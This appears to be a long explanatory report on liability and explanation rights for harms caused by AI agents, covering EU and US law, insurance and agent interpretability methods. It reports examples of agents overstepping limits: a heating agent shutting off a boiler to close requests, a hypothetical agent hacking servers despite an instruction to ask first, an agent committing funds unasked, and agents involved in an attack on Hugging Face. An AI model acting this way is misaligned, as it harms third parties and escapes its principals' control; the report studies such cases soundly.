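The European Parliament and Council's directive lets victims claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Only natural persons can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A neighbour in the flat below could therefore claim for damaged furniture, but a company using that flat as an office could not. The directive also drops the old law's €500 threshold for property damage.

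The directive does not allow a claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. This excludes much of what agents are likely to do wrong, such as paying the wrong person, cancelling a booking or rejecting a job applicant unfairly. Hugging Face would also be unable to claim, because it is a company. The directive therefore helps most when an agent affects the physical world, but most agents so far work with documents, code and payments.

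A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within its control. An integrator that can still update the agent would therefore remain responsible if a new version of the model began to turn off boilers. If an update or the system's continued learning substantially changes the product, the law treats it as a new product from that moment.

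The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. The published research on reward hacking would make this defence difficult for the integrator in the heating case. Countries can remove the defence for specific types of product if they justify doing so.

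The directive will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

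EU countries must put the directive into national law by the same date. In June 2026, Jones Day found draft bills in Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania, among others, while Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many countries were not making progress. A delay would matter to the neighbour because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. Until then, courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

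### Evidence and the burden of proof

The neighbour still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The European Parliament and Council made this easier by giving claimants a right to evidence. Once the neighbour has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the integrator must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court can require the integrator to present a trace in a form an outsider can understand. If the integrator fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the agent was defective.

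The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Such requirements can include a legal duty to log the product's operation. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

The presumption that matters most for AI applies when a claimant has received the evidence but still finds the case excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The neighbour would not have to explain how the model works, or why that makes the case hard to prove. The integrator can rebut any of these presumptions.

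In the heating case, the presumptions may help the neighbour less than they appear to. The log already shows that the agent turned off the heating, and a plumber can explain why the pipe burst. The dispute is over how much safety people are entitled to expect from the agent, which the judge has to decide however much evidence the integrator discloses. The presumptions would help more if the neighbour had to prove a defect in the model itself, and not just in how the integrator connected it to the boiler.

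The company that holds the evidence may not be the defendant. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warn that another company in the supply chain may control the logs that a supervisor needs. If only the property company kept the trace, the directive would not entitle the neighbour to obtain it by suing the integrator, because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

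The European Commission had planned similar help for claimants who sue for carelessness. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected. The withdrawal matters most to people the product directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by an agent or a company whose server an agent has broken into, because they have to rely on national rules of proof.

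### A chatbot as a product in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often doubted whether software is a product. The question was unusually difficult in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, as well as Google and others.

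In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for those about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

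Conway's distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, whose design largely determines what it says. It should be easier to apply to agents, because a command to turn off a boiler does not express an idea. Her decision does not bind other courts, but in the US the neighbour's lawyer could use it to argue that a claim can target an AI system's design without attacking speech, and that the company that developed the model may share liability with the company that sold the product.

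### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have drawn on medieval English animal law to propose a "canine agentic framework" for AI systems. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the framework classifies systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

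| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Pomeranian: a city's information chatbot | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients |
| No accountable owner | Fox: a free model that thousands of people copy and modify | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Weinstock compares AI agents to Pomeranians, pit bulls and wolves. Owners of Pomeranians would correct mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. Pit bulls would need closer regulation, and governments would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. He also suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. When nobody can trace a harmful agent to a person, he proposes liability like that of a corporation, backed by insurance pools or compensation funds.

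The heating agent is hard to classify. It has an owner and spends most of its time answering tenants and booking plumbers, which suggests a Pomeranian, but it can cause serious damage if it controls a boiler during a frost. A company can also make an agent much more dangerous in a minute by giving it another tool, whereas a dog's breed is fixed. The categories would work better if they applied to an agent together with its permissions. The same agent could then be a Pomeranian when the integrator sells it and a pit bull once a landlord connects it to the boiler.

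Under the traditional common law, according to Solicitors Journal, the keeper of a domesticated animal is typically liable only if at fault or aware that the animal was dangerous, whereas liability for a wild animal may be strict. If courts treated the heating agent as domesticated, the first flood might go uncompensated because nobody yet knew of the danger. But the same version of the software may serve hundreds of landlords, so once the integrator has heard of one frozen pipe, it knows about the danger in every building that uses that version.

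Harvard Magazine describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned the agents and investigators identified the company within days, so the agents were closer to escaped pit bulls. If a pit bull became a wolf whenever its owner lost control of it, the owner's worst failure of control might also make the owner harder to hold responsible.

### Dividing the loss

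Several companies may be responsible for the same flood. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full €2,400 from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. The EU directive uses this rule, so if one company cannot pay, the others bear the loss. Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the blame. In some jurisdictions, each defendant then pays only its own share, so if one is bankrupt, the neighbour bears the loss of that share.

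IMDA explores, but does not recommend, a scheme in which companies share strict liability. The law would name a group of companies, such as the developer, the integrator and the deployer, and victims could claim from any of them. One company, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the accident, might have to pay first. The companies would then divide the cost according to their responsibility, including how much control each had. Most of the working group thought the existing common law could deal with many cases.

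To test the options, the group imagined a user, Alice, asking her personal agent to book a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is unavailable because the cloud provider is doing maintenance. Although Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action, it hacks into the provider's servers and exposes other customers' data. Under negligence, these customers might recover nothing if Alice and every company had taken reasonable care. Under shared strict liability, they could collect compensation first and leave the companies to argue about the technical evidence.

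In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would keep liability based mainly on fault. The paper classifies uses of AI by who plans what. If a person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the person to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent replaces the goal with another, Yao treats this as a frolic, which releases the user and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design. When people act on an AI's advice, as when lawyers file invented citations, Yao would divide the blame according to how clearly the system disclosed its uncertainty.

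A court would use the log to classify the harmful step, checking whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals led from that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission, and whether the step was high-risk and lacked confirmation. Yao applies this to an agent whose user, Sebastian Heyneman, wanted a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so the agent had not gone on a frolic, but Yao argues that a general request for access to Davos should not authorise such a payment. The companies that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step may therefore be liable.

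Yao's approach gives the same result in the heating case. The agent turned off the heating to close a request, which was the property company's own goal. The integrator would bear most or all of the loss because it let the agent take a risky step without confirmation. The property company would share the blame if it had knowingly turned off a safeguard requiring confirmation.

The table divides the €2,400 under both schemes, using invented percentages because neither paper sets any. In the first column, the integrator bears 50 per cent because it connected the model to the boiler, the property company 30 per cent because it chose the goal, and the developer 20 per cent because it trained the model. The second column assumes that a court assigned the property company 40 per cent because it had switched off an approval step after a clear warning.

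| | Shared strict liability (IMDA) | Fault by type of interaction (Yao) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | €1,200 | €1,440 |
| Property company | €720 | €960 |
| Developer | €480 | €0 |
| Neighbour receives if the property company is bankrupt | €2,400 | €1,440, if each company owes only its own share |

If no approval step had existed, the integrator would probably owe the full €2,400 under Yao's approach.

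The comparison with an independent contractor is weak because an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued, so the integrator has to take the contractor's place. The comparison could also reward a landlord for paying less attention, because a client who leaves the methods to somebody else is less exposed to liability than one who supervises them. Yao partly deals with this by holding users responsible for knowingly granting broad powers, but a landlord who never looked at the settings would still be better off than one who read the warning and made a bad choice.

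Yao's approach also depends on the log, which a potential defendant usually controls. The paper therefore proposes that courts hold missing or selective logs against the company responsible for keeping them, much as the EU directive does when a defendant withholds evidence.

### Supplier terms and insurance

Companies can change these shares by contract. In the Singapore group's example, the integrator's terms make users responsible for everything the agent does and warn that it may act unexpectedly. Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier owes to about a year's fees, and some require the customer to cover claims arising from its use of the product. If the property company had agreed to cover such claims, the integrator could pay the neighbour €2,400 and then demand all of it from the property company, regardless of how much control a court thought each had.

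The neighbour has signed nothing, so these terms generally can't reduce the neighbour's claim, and the EU directive prohibits any contract that would. The directive leaves businesses mostly free to bargain among themselves. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can even agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. Members of the IMDA group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the risk reached the party least able to refuse the terms. Singapore's law already restricts some unfair disclaimers, and the group wanted further study of where the limits should be.

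Insurance can turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. Suppose 500 landlords each have 40 shut-offs a year, and one shut-off in 5,000 causes a €2,400 flood. An insurer would expect four floods and €9,600 in claims a year, so each landlord would pay €19.20 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with confirmation steps and good logs, and notes that insurers already sell policies for AI liability. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced such a policy for small businesses in March 2026.

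Insurers rely on accidents being largely independent, but agents can cause many accidents at once. If all 500 landlords use the same agent and an update raises the flood rate to one in 500, the insurer faces €96,000 in claims from 40 floods, ten times what it collected to cover them. It could not have predicted this increase from past claims. An insurer might limit how many customers of one integrator it covers, or require notice before each update.

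### Would strict liability stop useful agents?

Some members of the Singapore group feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market. Solicitors Journal adds that deterring innovation now could delay the improvements that make agents safer. If a company gives up an agent because it causes more harm than it is worth, strict liability has worked as intended. The objection is stronger when other people share the benefits. In the first example, the company stopped using the agent because each shut-off saved €0.30 but caused €0.48 of expected damage. If each shut-off also saved tenants €0.50 worth of waiting, and they paid nothing for that benefit, giving up the agent would leave people worse off overall.

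The group also heard that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike, which is true only of individual accidents. Over time, a careful company has fewer accidents and pays less. A more serious concern is that users may become careless if somebody else always pays. The EU directive limits this among victims by letting courts reduce their compensation if they contributed to their own loss, but it has no comparable rule for a deployer whose carelessness harms a third party. The manufacturer would have to recover the money from that deployer under national law or their contract.

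IMDA mentions narrower versions of strict liability, such as applying it only to high-risk uses or only up to a maximum amount. A cap would make insurance cheaper, but victims of the worst accidents would bear any losses above it. The EU directive rules out financial ceilings on a manufacturer's liability.

Another problem is that small deployers may be unable to pay. A landlord with €1,000 in the bank cannot pay for a €2,400 flood, and the threat of losing €2,400 deters it no more than the threat of losing €1,000. Making the integrator liable first, as the directive in effect does, helps when the integrator is larger. But many integrators are start-ups, and a few people can now build an agent that thousands of businesses use.

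Legislators could require deployers or integrators to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. That would protect the neighbour even if both companies were nearly bankrupt. It would also give insurers considerable power over who may use an agent. If no insurer would cover agents with access to a boiler, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, even for a landlord whose agent had to maintain a minimum temperature and had never caused a flood.

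## What counts as an explanation and what the law requires

Under strict liability, the neighbour could recover €2,400 without anybody finding out why the agent turned off the heating. A judge deciding whether a company was careless would need an explanation, and so would the engineer who has to stop the agent from doing it again, but they would mean different things by the word.

### Five kinds of explanation

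A record can show accurately what an agent did without showing why. In the heating case, it might show that a noise complaint arrived at 22.14, that the agent sent the command to turn off the heating at 22.15, and that it closed the request at 22.16. An agent instructed to save gas might have produced the same three entries.

A causal account identifies the factors that produced the action. For example, the agent turned off the heating because a closed request counted towards its goal, it had access to the boiler, and the goal gave no weight to the pipes. Even if every entry in the record is right, such an account is not faithful unless those factors produced the decision.

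A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result. If the property company had counted only requests that ended in a repair, the agent might have called an engineer. Someone can test this by running the agent again with that goal, without understanding how the model works. But a counterfactual can miss a cause. Suppose the agent would have turned off the heating an hour later anyway, to save gas in an empty flat. The pipe would then have frozen even without the complaint, although the complaint led to the actual shut-off.

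A justification gives reasons for an action that the law accepts. A smell of gas would be such a reason for a shut-off, but a noise would hardly justify one during a frost. The reasons that justify an action need not be the ones that caused it. If an inspection later found a gas leak, the shut-off would look sensible, but the leak would not be why the agent did it.

Finally, a general description covers how the system works, including the heating agent's goal, tools and spending limit. These were the same for the requests that ended well, so the description can't explain why this one ended with a burst pipe.

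### Who needs which explanation

| Who asks | Purpose | What they mainly need |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | To contest a decision | A counterfactual, and the justification they have to rebut |
| Court | To assign fault | A record, a causal account that includes human choices, and any justification |
| Regulator | To prevent a recurrence | A general description, with records and causes from many incidents |
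| Engineer | To repair the agent | A record detailed enough to reproduce the failure, and a causal account of it |

A court and an engineer both need to know what caused an agent's action, but at different levels of detail. An engineer may want to know which words in the complaint led the model to choose the boiler. That would hardly help a judge, who has to decide whether the property company should have given the agent access to the boiler at all.

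*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, makes a similar division. According to the survey, the people who use an agent want to know why they got a result, how the agent reached it and what it means for them. The survey proposes a standard package of evidence for each outcome, including a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls, and digital fingerprints that show whether anybody has altered the records. Nobody has yet tested the package on a deployed agent.

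The survey assigns third parties only "aggregate transparency", meaning information about the system's overall effects. The neighbour might learn from this that the agent had handled 4,000 requests and caused two floods. That could help the neighbour argue that the product was unsafe, but they would still need the record of this flood to connect the agent to the damage.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

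Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

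The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, so lawyers disputed for years whether people had a right to one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have this right.

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, her own value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the result.

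The Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and clearly enough for the person affected to contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

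The ruling therefore requires a causal account in plain language. But it also allows a national court to accept a counterfactual showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, which may reveal much less than a causal account.

Suppose a lender averages three marks out of 100, for age, address and payment history, and lends to anyone with an average of at least 60. It refuses an applicant with marks of 80, 30 and 55, because her average is 55. "Equal weighting" is an accurate general description of this system, but it doesn't explain why she was refused. She would have qualified with 45 for her address, or with 70 for her payment history. Both counterfactuals are true, so a lender that wanted to avoid discussing how it marks neighbourhoods could mention only the payment history. That would help an applicant who wants to qualify next year, but one who suspects discrimination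 needs to see all three marks.

### Notices of reasons in US credit law

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant either the specific reasons or that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

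According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors the lender really considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can therefore be a sufficient reason, even if the notice doesn't mention how many years the lender wanted. Such a notice gives a causal account, but only by naming the causes. An applicant may learn less from it than under the European ruling, but every rejected applicant at least learns that reasons exist, whereas a European has to know about Article 15 and make a request.

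Regulation B also provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, which suits a scoring formula with a fixed set of factors. An agent that searches the web may reject an applicant because of a newspaper article about another person with the same name. No reason on the checklist covers that, so the lender would have to find out the real reason and write it out.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

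Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help companies identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. An agent's log could arguably comply if it recorded each command and its time but not why the agent chose it. Article 12 also does not give affected people access to the log.

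Jenkins and colleagues stress that logs and explanations support legal compliance but do not amount to it. They also have to be faithful, suit their audience and reach someone who can intervene. A complete log of the heating command would not have protected anyone if the plumber's lawyer was the first to read it, because by then it would have been too late to intervene.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to establish their authorities.

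Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This explanation has to include a general description of how the system was involved and some account of the individual case, which could mean either what caused the decision or what justifies it.

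It is unclear when this right takes effect. The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not Article 86, which is in another chapter. Going by the wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the classification it depends on does not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it has nothing to explain because no system is legally high-risk yet.

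An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the Article 86 right to an explanation to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, which may not count as "solely" automated under the GDPR. Many companies will add a human approval step to their agents, so explaining these decisions could become the main use of Article 86.

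### Which of forty steps is the decision

All these rights depend on somebody being able to identify a decision. Suppose the property company uses another agent to screen applicants for a caretaker's job, and the agent takes forty steps to process one application. At step 9, it summarises a reference that calls the applicant reliable but mentions that he leaves early on Fridays to collect his daughter. The summary reads "limited availability". At step 31, the agent marks him below the threshold, partly because of this summary, and at step 40 it sends a rejection.

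If the rejection email counts as the decision, the company can truthfully explain that the applicant's mark was too low, but this wouldn't help him because he wouldn't learn about the reference. If every step counts as a decision, he may receive forty explanations, most of them about opening files. The Court of Justice has already ruled that a description of every step is not enough.

In the earlier *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the same court considered a credit agency that only calculated a score, leaving a lender to accept or refuse the customer. It held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The judgment concerned two separate companies, and no court seems to have applied it to steps within one agent. But the same reasoning would support treating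 the step that effectively settled the result as the decision, even if it came well before the last step.

It would make sense to treat the rejection as the decision and the forty steps as the procedure the company has to explain. The explanation should then name the few steps that made a difference, including step 9. To do this, the company must be able to identify those steps. The law firm Steptoe warns that it is difficult to understand how an agent produced a result when its decisions are spread over many steps.

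Having a person approve the agent's decisions does not necessarily remove this duty. If the property manager approves 200 rejections in ten minutes, she is drawing strongly on the agent's marks, so the *SCHUFA* reasoning could still bring them under Article 22. She may also be unable to explain them. As Jenkins and colleagues point out, a supervisor may see only the final output even though the important event happened much earlier.

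### Whether the neighbour has a right to an explanation

The rejected caretaker was at least the subject of a decision, but the agent that turned off the heating was dealing with a noise complaint and a boiler, and may have had no information about the neighbour.

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and the Court of Justice requires a company to explain how it used a person's data to reach a result. The neighbour could argue that Article 22 covers any automated decision that significantly affects a person, as a flood certainly does, but if the agent used none of their data, the company has nothing to explain under this requirement. Even if the neighbour had sent the complaint, so that the agent processed their name and flat number, it would not have used the name in deciding to turn off the heating. The neighbour could ask for a copy of the data, but would learn little from it.

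Article 86 of the AI Act is unlikely to help either. For an agent that handles repair requests for a landlord, the closest category in the Act's list of high-risk uses is safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The agent probably falls outside that category, which Article 86 excludes anyway.

Article 85 is open to more people, since the neighbour does not have to be the subject of a decision to use it. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or company with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. But turning off the heating might not infringe the Act, and even a successful complaint informs the authority and not necessarily the neighbour.

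A job applicant rejected by an agent may therefore have two rights to an explanation, while a neighbour whose home the agent floods has none under these laws. The neighbour would have to sue and obtain the trace through the court, which is slower. The disclosure rules for defective products are one possible way to obtain it.

Sending the neighbour the whole trace could expose messages from other tenants. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the logging that makes an agent accountable can also become surveillance. They suggest giving different people access to different parts of the record. The neighbour needs the heating commands and the temperatures, but not the name of whoever complained about the noise.

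### Would testing or compensation be better?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, and the right leaves each of them to challenge a complicated system alone.

Explanations of individual decisions can also conceal a pattern across them. Suppose an employer tells 300 rejected applicants that they had too little experience. Each may accept this, and it may be true. But if a regulator submitted identical applications under different names, it might find that the employer's AI agent demands more experience from some groups than others. No applicant could discover that from an explanation of their own rejection, however faithful.

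The case for other remedies is even stronger in an accident. The neighbour would rather have €2,400 than an account of how the agent interpreted a complaint. Testing the product in winter conditions might have prevented the flood, and money a company spends on explaining thousands of trivial decisions cannot be spent on such tests.

The usual reply is that people often need an explanation before they can use any other remedy. The Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) makes this point in its guide for companies, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which mentions compensation claims and legal action. CK's dispute supports it. She had received a score suggesting very good credit, and she couldn't contest the assessment that had led to the refusal until somebody told her how it differed from that score. Unlike someone with water coming through the ceiling, an applicant whose reference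 an agent has misread usually doesn't know that something has gone wrong, and won't claim compensation unless somebody reveals the error.

Testing depends on explanations too, because testers have to know what to look for. Before the flood, hardly anybody would have tested how the agent responded to a noise complaint about an empty flat during a frost. With a causal account of the first burst pipe, the integrator could add that test, which would benefit every other landlord who uses the agent. The integrator needs this account, though the neighbour doesn't, and a regulator should be able to check that the integrator has acted on it.

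## Why an agent's multi-step decisions are hard to explain

The integrator wants to know why its agent turned off the heating during a frost, so it can prevent this in other buildings. The integrator has the log, the agent's written reasoning and the software. That is more than many accident investigators have, but the integrator may still not find the cause.

### Where the reasons get lost

At each step, the language model computes what to write next from its input, using billions of numerical parameters set during training. No single parameter stands for frost or pipes, so an engineer could read them all and still not know why the model turned off the boiler instead of calling a plumber. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists this opacity among the main risks of agents, because outsiders can barely observe how an agent divides up its goal or sets priorities.

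A credit-scoring model can be just as opaque, but it makes one calculation and stops. An agent's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. Suppose the heating agent wrote at step 3 that nobody would be affected because the flat was empty, then turned off the heating at step 9. The empty flat easily explains step 9 on its own, but the agent made its mistake at step 3, when it overlooked the neighbour. Zhu and colleagues warn that a small early error can spread through every task that depends on it.

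Some of what the agent saw may no longer exist. It may have checked a weather site that forecast a low of 4°C, but the page shows a different forecast by the time anyone investigates. If the log contains only the page's address, nobody can tell whether the agent ignored the frost or had no information about it. The integrator could save a copy of every page and tool result, but it would then be storing many private messages from tenants.

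Running the agent again may not reproduce the event. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and one different word can change the rest of the run. Even with the randomness turned off, servers may do the arithmetic in a slightly different order, which can change the word the model picks. The developer may also have replaced the model since the accident. And the integrator would need to run the test in a simulated building, because repeating the event in the real one could freeze its pipes.

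Repeated runs can still show how often something happens. Suppose the agent turns off the heating in 30 of 100 simulated runs with its original goal, and in 5 of 100 when only completed repairs count as closed requests. The goal clearly matters, but the agent sometimes turns off the heating without it, so nobody can be certain that the goal caused this shut-off. If the original goal never prevents a shut-off that would otherwise have happened, it accounts for 25 of the 30. The probability that this shut-off depended on the goal is then 25/30, or about 83 per cent. That could satisfy a civil court, which normally asks what is more likely than not, but an engineer would still want to know what causes the other five shut-offs.

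Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. In October, during another task, the agent may have saved a note that the flat didn't need heating. The trace of the January shut-off would show the agent retrieving that note, but not why the agent had written it. An agent can also forget something it did. During the Hugging Face incident, technical resets returned some agents to an earlier state, and METR found one agent reasoning about messages it had written but did not remember sending.

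Finally, several agents may share the work. Zhu and colleagues describe a design in which one agent breaks down the task, another uses the tools and both draw on a shared memory. In the heating case, the planner might assign the job of stopping the noise, and the second agent might turn off the boiler and report that the noise had stopped. The planner wouldn't have been told that the heating was off, and the second agent might not have been told that the flat was empty, so neither agent's record alone would explain the burst pipe. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random from the Hugging Face incident, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

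### How errors accumulate

An investigator who is usually right about a single step can easily be wrong about a whole run. Suppose the explanation of each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. For a run of twenty steps, the chance that all twenty explanations are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If an investigator has a 95 per cent chance of explaining each step of an agent's decision correctly, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of explaining all forty steps of a forty-step decision correctly is about 0.13. To have a 90 per cent chance of explaining a twenty-step decision correctly, the investigator would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time at each step.

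The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can affect the explanation of many steps. An investigator who wrongly believes that the agent knew about the frost will probably misread everything it did afterwards. If errors always came together, the whole account would be right 95 per cent of the time, but in the other 5 per cent all twenty explanations would be wrong. At the other extreme, if no account ever had more than one error, none would be completely right, because an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 error per account would mean that each had exactly one.

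Errors probably cluster to some extent, so the chance of a flawless account is likely higher than 0.36. But clustering would also make the flawed accounts worse and harder to recognise, because their errors would support one another.

An explanation also doesn't need to cover every step. If three of twenty steps settled the result, the chance of explaining all three correctly is about 0.86. But someone first has to identify those three, and a mistake there makes the rest of the explanation much less useful.

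### Methods made for single predictions

Researchers developed many of the best-known explanation methods for models that make one prediction at a time. Feature attribution, a common approach, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

One such method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a refused loan, it makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records how the model scores each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which details mattered for applications like this one, though it doesn't describe the whole model.

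SHAP, or SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a lender's model gives an application 40 points with no details, 60 with only the income, 50 with only the address, and 80 with both. If the income comes first, it adds 20 points and the address adds another 20. If the address comes first, it adds 10 and the income adds 30. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it assigns 25 points to the income and 15 to the address, which together make up the whole difference between 40 and 80. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the averages.

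Both methods work best with a fixed list of inputs and a single output. An agent's run has many outputs, and the agent writes some of its own inputs. In the earlier example of the rejected caretaker, SHAP might correctly show that the words "limited availability" lowered his mark at step 31. But it would not show that the agent had written those words itself at step 9, when it misread a reference. Someone could apply SHAP to step 9 as well, but would then need a way to combine the two results.

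In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature attribution with diagnosis based on traces. They first tested attribution on the easy task of deciding whether a job advertisement is for work in IT. They changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept the same ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, a simple statistical model scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61. Even for single predictions, the explanations were less stable for the more complicated model.

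The researchers then examined two sets of agent runs. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. In AssistantBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read the trace of each run without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged violations of six requirements. The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

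| Requirement | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep actions in line with the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% |
| Keep track of the current state | 53% | 19% |
| Call tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| Follow the plan | 21% | 13% |

State tracking distinguished failed runs from successful ones most clearly. An agent loses track of the state when, for example, it proceeds as if it had already cancelled a flight that is still booked. This problem was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with the problem and 73.5 per cent of those without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe these as slow failures, in which the early steps look reasonable but inconsistencies build up until the agent can't recover.

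The percentages imply that GPT-5 flagged state tracking in only 16 runs, of which 6 succeeded, so two more successes would have raised the success rate from 37.5 to 50 per cent. They also imply 31 successes overall, although the paper reports 28. The correlation doesn't show that losing track of state caused the failures, because difficult tasks may produce both. Agents that succeeded made more incorrect tool calls, perhaps because they attempted more.

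The AssistantBench results are even weaker evidence, because only two runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 48 per cent of the failures and in neither success. It also flagged a departure from the goal in both successes, but this doesn't show that departing from the goal helps an agent succeed.

The researchers compared the methods directly by training a simple model to predict, from GPT-5's six labels, whether an airline run would succeed, and then applying SHAP to that model. Alignment with the goal ranked first, followed closely by state tracking and correct tool calls. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise what matters across many runs but can't locate the failure in a particular one.

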